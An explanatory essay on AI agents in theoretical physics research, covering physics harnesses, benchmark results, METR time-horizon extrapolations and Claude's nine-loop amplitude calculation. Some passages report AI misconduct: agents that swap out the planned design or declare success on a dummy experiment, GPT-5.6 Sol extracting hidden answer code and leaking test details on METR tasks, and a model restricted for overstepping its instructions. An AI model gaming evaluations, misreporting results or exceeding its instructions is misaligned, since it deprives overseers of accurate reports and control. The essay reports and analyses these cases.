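In physics-intern, every claim has a status. An agent called the orchestrator poses a question and gives it to a worker, which either derives an answer or computes one in Python. The orchestrator turns the answer into a hypothesis, and a reviewer, whose job is to attack it, returns "verified", "refuted" or "inconclusive". Once verified, the hypothesis becomes an established result that later work can build on. A senior critic periodically reads the whole project, and if it objects to an established result, an adjudicator decides whether the result keeps its status. In one run the critic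 claimed that a formula gave a probability of 6.78, which is impossible. The adjudicator evaluated the formula with the same input, got about 0.25, and dismissed the objection.

Hugging Face counted 234 objections across 70 problems in its run with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 15% were against established results, and the adjudicator upheld 60% of those. If the adjudicator was right, the reviewer had accepted about 20 wrong or poorly supported results that were caught later. Reviewing and criticising made up about 37% of the text the agents wrote, slightly more than deriving and computing.

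PhysMaster addresses the problem the two physicists faced after eight months, which was whether to persist with a method. It keeps several complete attempts at a problem and treats them as branches of a tree. In each round, it gives every branch v a score and continues with the highest:

Q_v / N_v + C √( ln(N_parent + 1) / N_v )

Q_v is the total reward the critic has given that branch, N_v is the number of times the search has visited it, N_parent is the number of visits to the branch it grew from, and C sets how strongly the search favours branches it has visited less. Suppose one method has had eight visits with an average reward of 0.6, and another has had one visit with a reward of 0.4. With nine visits to the parent and C = 0.5, the scores are about 0.87 and 1.16, so the search goes back to the second method despite its lower average reward. This makes an agent less likely to spend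 a whole run on the first idea that looked plausible. But the rewards come from another language model, and the search will keep returning to a flawed attempt if the critic overrates it.

Get Physics Done relies more on advance planning and on the physicist. It divides a project into phases, plans the next one in detail and only sketches the later ones. It also sets notation and sign conventions for the whole project, because two derivations can each be correct under their own conventions but give a wrong answer when combined. Mishra-Sharma's agent also had trouble with conventions. If an alternative method looks promising, the physicist can open a separate branch for it and compare the results later.

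Physical Superintelligence lists three papers that used or cited its harness. This shows that physicists find the harness useful, but not how much it adds. In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Halverson (2026), a physicist at Northeastern University who also works with Physical Superintelligence, estimates that agents in general have made machine-learning projects in string theory about ten times easier to implement. He calls the figure his research group's honest estimate. He also tells students to check every step of an agent's work at the source, because a convincing wrong derivation is worse than none.

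### What a harness adds to the same model

Running the same model on the same problems with and without a harness shows what the harness contributes. Hugging Face did this with CritPt, a set of 70 research-level theoretical physics problems, each with a definite answer such as a formula or a number.

The only problem whose solution is public concerns a quantum computer in which four physical quantum bits store the information of two. The built-in checks miss some errors. The task is to find F(p), the probability that the stored state is still correct after passing the checks, if each operation fails with probability p. An agent has to sort about a million combinations of errors, which is tedious but straightforward for a program. Without a harness, Gemini 3 Flash, a small model, solved the problem in 2 of 40 attempts. It usually answered F(p) = 1, which would mean that noise never corrupts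 a state that passes the checks. With physics-intern, it solved the problem in all 20 attempts.

Extra computation alone did not have this effect. Hugging Face also had the model produce many answers and repeatedly combine the best ones, which took about 24 calls and succeeded 35% of the time. One successful run of physics-intern took ten calls. If most of the early answers were F(p) = 1, the combining procedure only repeated the same mistake. A simpler harness, in which one manager agent wrote the instructions for all the others, succeeded 85% of the time. However, the problem is among the easier ones in CritPt.

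On the full set, physics-intern raised the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 17.7% to 31.4%, Gemini 3 Flash from 8.6% to 15.7%, and the open model Kimi K2.6 from 8.0% to 21.4%. These comparisons hold the model fixed but not the amount of computation. When Hugging Face ran Kimi K2.6 on its own computers without the harness, the model reached its output limit of 65,536 tokens before answering on 56 of the 70 problems, so some of its gain came from having room to finish. With the harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost less than $5.

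The 31.4% score was slightly above the best on the CritPt leaderboard in May 2026, which was 30.6% by OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Pro. Companies have since released several much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the score is a poor guide to what agents can do on CritPt now. Stronger models may also gain less from a harness like this one. In Hugging Face's preliminary tests, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 gained less than the Gemini models, perhaps because their training already covered some of what the harness supplies.

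PhysMaster's evidence comes from PRL-Bench, which has longer tasks. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (*PRL-Bench*, 2026) built it from 100 papers published since August 2025 in *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal. They chose papers that rest on derivation or calculation and left out those that need large datasets or special simulation software. Working with more than ten experts, they turned each paper into a task that states the motivation and goal but not the method. Agents can run code but can't search the internet, where they might find the paper. Another language model grades the answers and intermediate steps against a list of points. Miao and colleagues report that each task would take a doctoral student in the right specialty more than six hours.

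In Miao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 44.76 out of 100 with a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and 51.08 with PhysMaster. The weaker Qwen-3.5-Plus rose from 18.88 to 36.50. Codex, a harness with no special knowledge of physics, scored 48.62 with GPT-5.4, so it achieved about three fifths of PhysMaster's gain. In condensed matter physics, Codex did better than PhysMaster, scoring 55.55 against 48.98.

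Scores from different versions of PRL-Bench aren't comparable. In Zhang and colleagues' original test, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 44.27. In the later test, which used a different judge and revised scoring, the same model scored 23.27 without PhysMaster. This 21-point difference between the two gradings is larger than almost any difference either team measured between harnesses.

### How long runs fail

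Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors in their original test. For most models, about half came from choosing the wrong formula or physical model, and another 20–30% were calculation mistakes. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, 64% of errors were incomplete or unsupported answers. It often repeated derivations, corrected itself, and added unsupported assumptions to keep the argument consistent, until the whole attempt failed.

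PRL-Bench leaves out one of the main difficulties of long projects, which is that an early mistake can ruin later work. Its designers made the parts of each task relatively independent to give a fairer picture of what a model can do. The stages of the decay calculation depend on one another, so an agent that scores well on PRL-Bench could still fail at that calculation.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at machine-learning research in which the failures that come with longer projects are easier to see. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the ideas, plans and evaluations, and Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three of the attempts failed. The fourth led to a paper on detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to a conference for AI-written research.

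The agent drifted from the plan in all three failed attempts. In one, it had to combine two existing methods so that a model could learn to plan ahead in an unpredictable environment. Training ran into time limits with only 1% of the steps complete. The agent treated the slowness as a programming error and replaced the design with a simpler, standard method, which it described as more efficient and closer to current research. The new program might have worked, but it would not have tested the original idea, and checking only whether the code ran would not have revealed this.

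Loss of context caused smaller mistakes that were hard to trace. As sessions grew longer, the agent made up new settings for its experiments instead of using those in the plan, and called its own functions incorrectly. When it drafted the paper, it relied on recent files and forgot the early ones, so the draft read like a list of experiments without explaining why they were done. Trehan and Chopra had the agent keep a settings file and write a log at the end of each session, much as Mishra-Sharma did. This helped, but the logs and files multiplied until they needed managing too.

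Agents also declared success too early. They reported validating a hypothesis when the experiment had only a dummy reward signal, or when the method they compared against scored less than a tenth of its published result. The agent evaluating the experiments often missed this because it read a summary by the agent that ran them, not the raw output. Trehan and Chopra recommend having evaluators work from raw logs and measurements.

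Four attempts with models from 2025 can show that these failures happen but not how often, and the two researchers didn't measure which of their fixes worked. Of the three failures, newer systems have most clearly reduced the loss of context. When GPT-5.4 was used with PhysMaster, the share of its PRL-Bench failures in which a required part was missing fell from 50.8% to 37.6%, which Miao and colleagues attribute partly to PhysMaster's memory. Mistakes in derivation and calculation made up a larger share of the remaining failures. The evidence on drift is only indirect. Mishra-Sharma's agent kept working towards its original goal for days, but it had a numerical target and a reference to keep it on that goal, and Trehan and Chopra's agents had neither.

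Agents' tendency to declare success too early has been harder to fix. Hugging Face notes that GPT 5.4 and 5.5 sometimes settle too quickly and confidently on a tempting wrong answer. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), You, Ke and colleagues found a related weakness in much newer models. Their benchmark contains 56 projects that 42 physicists had already carried out. The projects took a little over 8,000 hours in total, or about 140 hours each, so the reported average of about 270 days per project must be calendar time. An agent receives the kind of brief that a professor might give at the start of a project, and has to survey the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. It passes only if its numbers are right and the paper meets every requirement that the original researcher marked as essential.

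The benchmark's team tested 22 models three times on each project, and no model passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts (27%). Physicists reviewed GPT-6 Astra's attempts to find out what had gone wrong, and mostly found insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition rather than gaps in knowledge or failures to carry out the work. This suggests that current agents usually finish projects of this size and more often fail because they accept something they should have questioned. The benchmark includes experimental and computational physics, so the share may differ for theory alone.

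### Leaving an agent alone

How long an agent can work unattended also depends on whether people trust it to stay within its instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI described restricting a long-running model after it had overstepped its instructions. Persistence makes an agent useful over several days, but an agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles may treat a rule as another obstacle. A longer run also gives it more chances to do so before anyone checks. Zimmer and colleagues run their agents inside a sealed-off part of the computer so that a mistake can't damage the rest of the system, though this doesn't make the agents' results more reliable. Physical Superintelligence advises physicists to treat each turn of an agent like a graduate student's work and to begin in a "supervised" mode with frequent checkpoints. They can switch to a "balanced" mode with fewer checkpoints once they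 know how far they can trust the agent on their own problem.

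## From tasks of hours to projects of years

Mishra-Sharma's agent worked alone for a few days, while the invented decay calculation took 1,600 hours of human labour. To estimate when agents could handle projects of that size, forecasters usually start from the time horizons published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

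### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times paid professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, doing tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finished in 4 and 9 hours, the task would count as √(4 × 9) = 6 hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

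An agent then attempts every task six times. METR scores the attempts and fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which (t/h)^β equals ¼.

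Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to a table in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. These two points give a β of about 0.6, so success falls slowly as tasks get longer. On this curve, the model would still complete about a third of 40-hour tasks but would reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than about 20 seconds. The 20-second figure can't be taken literally, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus similarly objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance at all.

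A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent also can't necessarily replace 12 hours of a staff member's work, because the people METR hires come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

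### The latest values

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) recounts that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it had tested in March. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

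To locate a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. If a model solves many of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of where its success would drop. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from about 5 to 61 hours, and Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the estimate was. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) introduced its current task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

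The way cheating is scored can affect a model's measured time horizon even more than the choice of tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding them gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

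The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which would take about 18 months at one doubling every four months. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The usual rule makes sense for research, since an agent that copies an answer hasn't shown that it could find one. But the rule may underestimate what the model can do, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

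METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, so they are weaker evidence than METR's own tables.

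The same update includes tasks that require more judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The working-week figure is therefore weak evidence of how models perform on work that a program can't score.

### Extrapolating to three years of work

A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year, so a three-year project for one person is about 6,000 hours of labour. Going from 16 hours in March 2026 to a project of L hours takes log₂(L/16) doublings, which is about 7 for a work-year and 8.6 for the three-year project.

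Estimates of how long these doublings will take depend on which past trend one expects to continue. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. Other estimates are close to four months. The trend since 2019 gives about 207 days, or just under seven months.

| Doubling time | 2,000-hour project | 6,000-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months (November 2027) | 25 months (April 2028) |
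| 4 months | 28 months (July 2028) | 34 months (January 2029) |
| 207 days | 47 months (February 2030) | 58 months (January 2031) |

Each date is when the 50% horizon would reach the given length if the starting value is right and the pace stays constant. Applying the dates to research also requires assuming that a 50% success rate is good enough and that software tasks with automatic scoring can stand in for research.

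An error in the starting value moves the date surprisingly little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the middle rate. Even a tenfold error would move the date by only 13 months. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra roughly fits the middle rate. Going from 16 to 40 hours takes 1.3 doublings, and a four-month doubling time would give 1.5 in the six months between March and the model's release in September.

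The pace of growth matters more, and ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The analysis did not test one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and true growth would be faster than measured.

Doubling the time horizon may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks barely got harder for AI as their length rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of this easy range between GPT-4 and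 o1, which makes the trend since 2019 a questionable guide to the future. Outside that range, difficulty rose close to linearly with the logarithm of human time, but nobody has data on whether this holds for tasks of a thousand hours.

Progress may also be speeding up. After an 11-week investigation of AI development at Anthropic, METR found that the company's models had improved on an index of benchmark scores about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, they would double about every two months instead of every four, and agents would reach the 6,000-hour project in September 2027.

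METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. But Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also includes unreleased models. Among public models, the reported change is much smaller, from a doubling every four months to one every 3.6 months.

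Other evidence suggests that agents fall behind people as work gets longer and more open-ended. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person produce the same improvement. METR measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR let six models each spend up to $10,000 per run. The two best gained about 1% and 1.5%, and no model's expenditure horizon was above $3,300. The estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and the test predates GPT-6 Astra. METR (2026) has since used a budget version of the contest as one of five tasks in its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5.

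Using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon makes the assumption about success rates stricter and the projected date later. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about 4 hours, two doublings below the 16 hours for 50% success. METR finds that the two horizons grow at very similar rates, so at the middle growth rate, 80% success on a 6,000-hour project would come about eight months after 50% success.

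The hardest assumption to test is that software tasks can stand in for physics. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. At the middle rate, each order of magnitude moves the projected date 13 months earlier or later.

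On the FrontierPhysics benchmark, no model passed more than 27% of its attempts at projects of about 140 hours. This is roughly similar to software tasks of that length, where a model with a 40-hour horizon and the same β as Opus 4.6 should succeed about 32% of the time. The two figures may be close by coincidence, since the β comes from another model and physicists chose the passing standard.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, and a single mistake does serious harm in very few tasks. In the decay calculation, a single wrong sign can waste a lot of work, depending on how soon someone catches it.

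### Why checking matters for length

The extrapolation treats a project as one task that an agent must get right in a single attempt. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. A research project usually lies between these extremes. Its stages build on one another, but someone can often check one stage before the next begins. In that case, an agent may be able to complete a project much longer than its time horizon.

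Suppose a 2,000-hour project consists of 125 stages of 16 hours each, and an agent has a 50% chance of getting any stage right. Without checks, the agent has to get every stage right the first time, which happens with probability 0.5^125, or about 2 × 10^−38. Now suppose a perfect checker examines each stage and the agent tries again whenever it fails. Each stage then takes two attempts on average, so the agent finishes after about 250 attempts, which is about twice the work of a flawless run, plus the work of checking.

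Real checkers accept some wrong results. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the false acceptance rate. On each attempt, the agent passes with a right result with probability p, or with a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted stage is right is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

When p = ½, this simplifies to 1/(1 + f), so the probability that all n accepted stages are right is 1/(1 + f)^n. The results below are for a work-year of 125 stages and a three-year project of 375.

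| False acceptance rate | All 125 stages right | All 375 stages right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 69% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 96% |

A checker that catches 99% of mistakes would usually let at least one through over a work-year. The risk is greater when stages are harder, because the agent submits more wrong attempts and the checker might accept any of them. If the agent gets a stage right only 10% of the time, it submits nine wrong attempts for every right one. With a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the chance that all 125 stages are right then drops from 88% to 33%.

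A check of the finished result can catch some errors that earlier checks missed. If 29% of complete runs succeed, a team with a reliable final check would need about three and a half runs on average to get one that passes. But the final check may not show which stage went wrong, so the team might have to repeat months of work to fix one sign error.

In the model, each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, but METR's data contradict this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the 125 stages split in the same way, the agent would get stuck on about 42 of them no matter how often it retried. To move on, it would need a different method, a different AI model or help from a person. A checker built on the same AI model could have the same weakness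 and accept the same mistake every time.

Some stages can't be checked separately. The physicists can't easily tell that their list of contributing processes is incomplete until a later number disagrees with a known result. If four stages can only be checked together, the agent has to get all four right in the same attempt. With a 50% chance of getting each stage right, it succeeds on average once in 16 attempts. That takes 64 stages of work, compared with 8 if each stage could be checked separately.

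An agent can also get every stage right and still drift away from the research question, as in Trehan and Chopra's failed projects. Someone therefore has to review the direction of a long project as well as its results.

The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem nearly met the conditions under which the model works, because Lean could check every step and the agents could follow Wiles's proof. Anthropic's agents completed it even though no measured time horizon was close to five years. New calculations in physics rarely have such a detailed plan or such a reliable checker.

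### How agents do on real research tasks

Ordinary research is far from these conditions, judging by OpenAI's internal figures. In its September report, people stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. At that rate, they would step in at more than 160 of the about 333 six-hour stages in a 2,000-hour project, even if every stage eventually succeeded. A person who steps in can offer more than a checker's verdict, by explaining what is wrong or suggesting another approach. But a researcher may also interrupt because the plan has changed, even when the agent is doing well.

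OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those for launching one and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. Work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that people must correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

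These figures rely on estimates at several steps. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and estimate how long a person would have taken, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so if they hand over harder ones as the agents improve, the success rates will understate the progress.

A curve of the same form as METR's, drawn through the two October figures, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. That is only slightly slower than on METR's tasks, but the horizon is far shorter. GPT-6 Astra reportedly manages a working week on METR's tasks, which is about 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours in OpenAI's own research.

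The same curves give a very different trend for 80% success. The horizon is about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which would mean a doubling every year and a half. Two points are weak evidence for a trend, and both values lie well outside the range of the tasks used. Still, agents could be getting better at tasks of several hours without becoming much more reliable on short ones. That would matter because, in the retry model, a project with hundreds of short stages depends on agents completing each one reliably unless a good checker catches the failures.

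### Forecasts for projects of months and years

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly METR's horizons grow. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it exceeding about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. If the working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra holds up, the outcome is near the top of her range.

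In a September 2026 paper covered in the Brazilian magazine Exame, more than 20 researchers tentatively extrapolate that AI could automate research projects of several months by mid-2028. This is close to the result of the middle rate above, a four-month doubling time, which would take the 50% horizon from 16 hours to about 1,000 hours, the length of a six-month project, by March 2028.

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it sooner than he does. These forecasts rely on AI speeding up its own development. They also concern AI research, so they could come true while agents still need help with a long calculation in physics.

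Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, expects much slower progress on real work. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a program can score, and that experts working in their own field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. His main evidence comes from inside AI companies, where he puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. For the best models, METR's trend predicts a horizon 33 times the OpenAI figure. He finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

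Naam makes a strong case that METR's horizons overstate what agents can do unaided in a real research group. His case for slow growth is weaker because it relies on the 80% success level and five months of data. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks, where agents succeed less than half the time, improved much faster.

Those figures also allow an extrapolation that doesn't use METR's tasks. The 50% horizon on real research tasks would have to double 11.4 times to go from 2.2 hours to 6,000 hours, or three years of work. If each doubling takes five months, starting in October 2026, the horizon would reach that length in mid-2031. With the 18-month doubling time from the 80% curves, it would take until the 2040s.

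## Theoretical physics calculations with an established method

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a former particle theorist who now writes about science, challenged AI companies to solve one of the big open problems in his old field, the calculation of scattering amplitudes. *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), a post on his blog 4gravitons, explains why he expected these problems to be hard for AI. Physicists knew how to solve them in principle but thought the calculations would take far more computing power than a university can afford. Later that month, two physicists at Anthropic told him that Claude had solved one of the problems, a calculation to nine loops.

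The nine-loop calculation resembles the invented decay calculation. It is a long chain of steps in which one wrong sign makes every later step wrong, and a group of specialists had been stuck on it since 2023. It differs in that its method was already published and its result is unusually easy to check.

### Amplitudes and loops

A scattering amplitude is a number that quantum theory assigns to one possible outcome of a particle collision. Squaring its size gives the probability of that outcome. The amplitude in this case involves six particles, so two might go in and four come out, or three go in and three come out. Its value depends on the particles' energies and directions, so physicists are looking for a formula.

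They calculate it as a series:

A = A₀ + gA₁ + g²A₂ + g³A₃ + ...

Here g measures the strength of the force, and A₃, for example, is the contribution from three loops. A loop is a closed path in a diagram of the collision, along which particles briefly appear and vanish. The calculation has to add up the contributions from every momentum these particles could carry. If g is 0.1, each extra loop improves the answer by roughly one decimal place, but the work grows exponentially or faster. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, and the most precise predictions in particle physics use five, according to ITHome's *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录*.

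Physicists can go much further in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a close but far more symmetric relative of the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons. "Planar" means that the calculation includes only diagrams that can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines. Caron-Huot, Dixon, von Hippel and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Gluon Amplitudes*, calculated the six-particle amplitude to seven loops. Dixon and Liu (2023), in *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*, added the eighth. Eight was still the limit in June 2026, when Dixon and Li described the state of the field in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*.

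The theory doesn't describe the real world, and a nine-loop amplitude has no practical application, as Peter Woit of Columbia University points out in *Some HEP-TH News* (2026). Some theorists want such results because patterns in them might suggest a way to redefine the theory using new geometrical objects.

### How the bootstrap works

Physicists can calculate an amplitude from integrals, as in the decay example, but the integrals are often too difficult. If they know enough about the form of the answer, they can "bootstrap" it instead, as *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) explains. They write down the most general answer that could be right, with unknown coefficients, and use physical rules to fix the coefficients.

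Suppose that an answer depends on two quantities, x and y, and must be a polynomial of degree two at most. The most general candidate has six unknowns:

ax² + bxy + cy² + dx + ey + f

If x and y describe identical particles, swapping them can't change the answer, so a = c and d = e, which leaves four unknowns. If the answer must also vanish whenever x is zero, then a, d and f are zero and only bxy remains. Finally, if an older calculation gives 3 when x and y are both 1, then b = 3, which gives the answer 3xy without evaluating an integral.

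The real calculation works the same way but with far more candidates. The functions are polylogarithms, which generalise the ordinary logarithm. Physicists encode each one as a sum of words in a small alphabet, whose letters stand for combinations of the particles' momenta. Each word has two letters per loop, so words at nine loops have 18 letters. A six-letter alphabet allows about 100 trillion such words. Rules about which letters can come first, last or side by side exclude nearly all of them, but a great many unknown coefficients remain.

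Each further rule gives linear equations for the coefficients. One of the strongest requires the amplitude to match a separate calculation, called the POPE, in the limit where two particles almost line up. Von Hippel wrote on his blog (4gravitons, 2016) that he and his collaborators discarded every guess that failed to match until only one was left.

### Two routes to nine loops

Anthropic's physicists used Claude Science, a harness for scientists, with the model Fable 5.1, which the company released to the public on 1 September. They first asked Claude which of the open problems it was most likely to solve. Their prompt, which Woit quotes, was a single sentence that named the amplitude, the theory and the number of loops. After that they mostly told the agent to keep going. One physicist wrote that he was going to sleep and asked for an update every four to six hours.

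ITHome reports that the agent worked for several days and found the amplitude in two ways. For the direct method, it wrote a general answer for the six-particle amplitude and eliminated candidates using Python and SymPy, a free algebra library.

The indirect route begins with a simpler object called a form factor, which describes, for example, two gluons colliding to produce a gluon and a Higgs boson. Gluons carry the strong force and produce most of the Higgs bosons at the Large Hadron Collider (Dixon, 2025, *Another 8 Loop Form Factor in Planar N=4 SYM*). In 2021 Lance Dixon, a physicist at the SLAC laboratory in California, was preparing a lecture when he noticed that the formulas for this form factor and the six-particle amplitude contain the same numbers. The number attached to a word in one formula is attached to the reversed word in the other, after the letters are translated. Physicists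 call this antipodal duality. By 2022 they had confirmed it for 93 million terms, but nobody could explain why it holds, according to a Quanta article that SoylentNews reposted.

At nine loops, the form factor has about 1.85 million unknown coefficients, too many for the system of equations to fit in the computer's memory. The agent used antipodal duality and other symmetries to guess part of the answer, which left 76,000 unknowns. At eight bytes per entry, a full table with as many equations as unknowns would shrink from about 27 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can hold. This reduction made the calculation possible, though the real difference in memory was probably smaller because physicists have ways to avoid storing the full table.

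The agent solved the equations using only whole numbers. Rounding errors would build up over so many steps, and exact fractions would soon have enormous numerators and denominators. The usual remedy is to keep only the remainder after division by a large prime number. If the prime were 7, 5 could stand for 1/3, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Every number then stays small and exact, and repeating the calculation with other primes recovers the true fractions and exposes most mistakes.

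One solution remained, and the agent translated it into the amplitude. The duality covers only a two-dimensional surface within the three-dimensional space of possible collisions, so the last step is to extend the result to the rest of that space. Dixon and Liu found that this extension left remarkably few ambiguities at eight loops. On one such surface, the nine-loop result has more than 30 billion terms, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

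Each route cost $1,000 to $2,000 at standard customer prices, mostly for running Claude. The Python programs on the direct route used 96 processors for a week, or about 16,000 processor-hours, which cost about $100. For comparison, a speaker at this year's main conference on amplitudes mentioned a different calculation that took 100,000 processor-hours.

The most interesting part of the run is the cut in the number of unknowns. The agent ran out of memory partway through a long calculation and changed its approach, as the two physicists did when their integrals failed. Its decision was easier than theirs, because the problem was hard to miss and Dixon's papers describe the duality in detail. Woit judges that Claude used known methods rather than inventing a new one. That seems right for the overall approach, although a good doctoral student would be proud of thinking to use a known symmetry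 to shrink a system of equations.

### Two weeks of checking

Anthropic sent the result to Dixon on 1 September, and he spent two weeks checking it before confirming it was correct. He was well prepared because his group had been training its own small language models to predict amplitudes with more loops, and had built tools that could test any candidate answer a machine produced. Claude had also returned its answer in the group's format.

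The bootstrap avoids much of the usual weakness of checking against known limits, because the coefficients must satisfy a very large number of conditions at once and a mistake in the starting assumptions would usually leave no solution. The two routes also check each other. The indirect route depends on an unproven duality, but the direct route does not have to go through the form factor. Anyone using these methods can also practice them at lower loops, where the answers are already published.

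Claude got the result before Dixon's own group did, so he had little reason to be generous. He compared the calculation to a house of cards, because one wrong sign or piece of code would make it collapse. Since he confirmed the result, the amplitude itself is quite secure.

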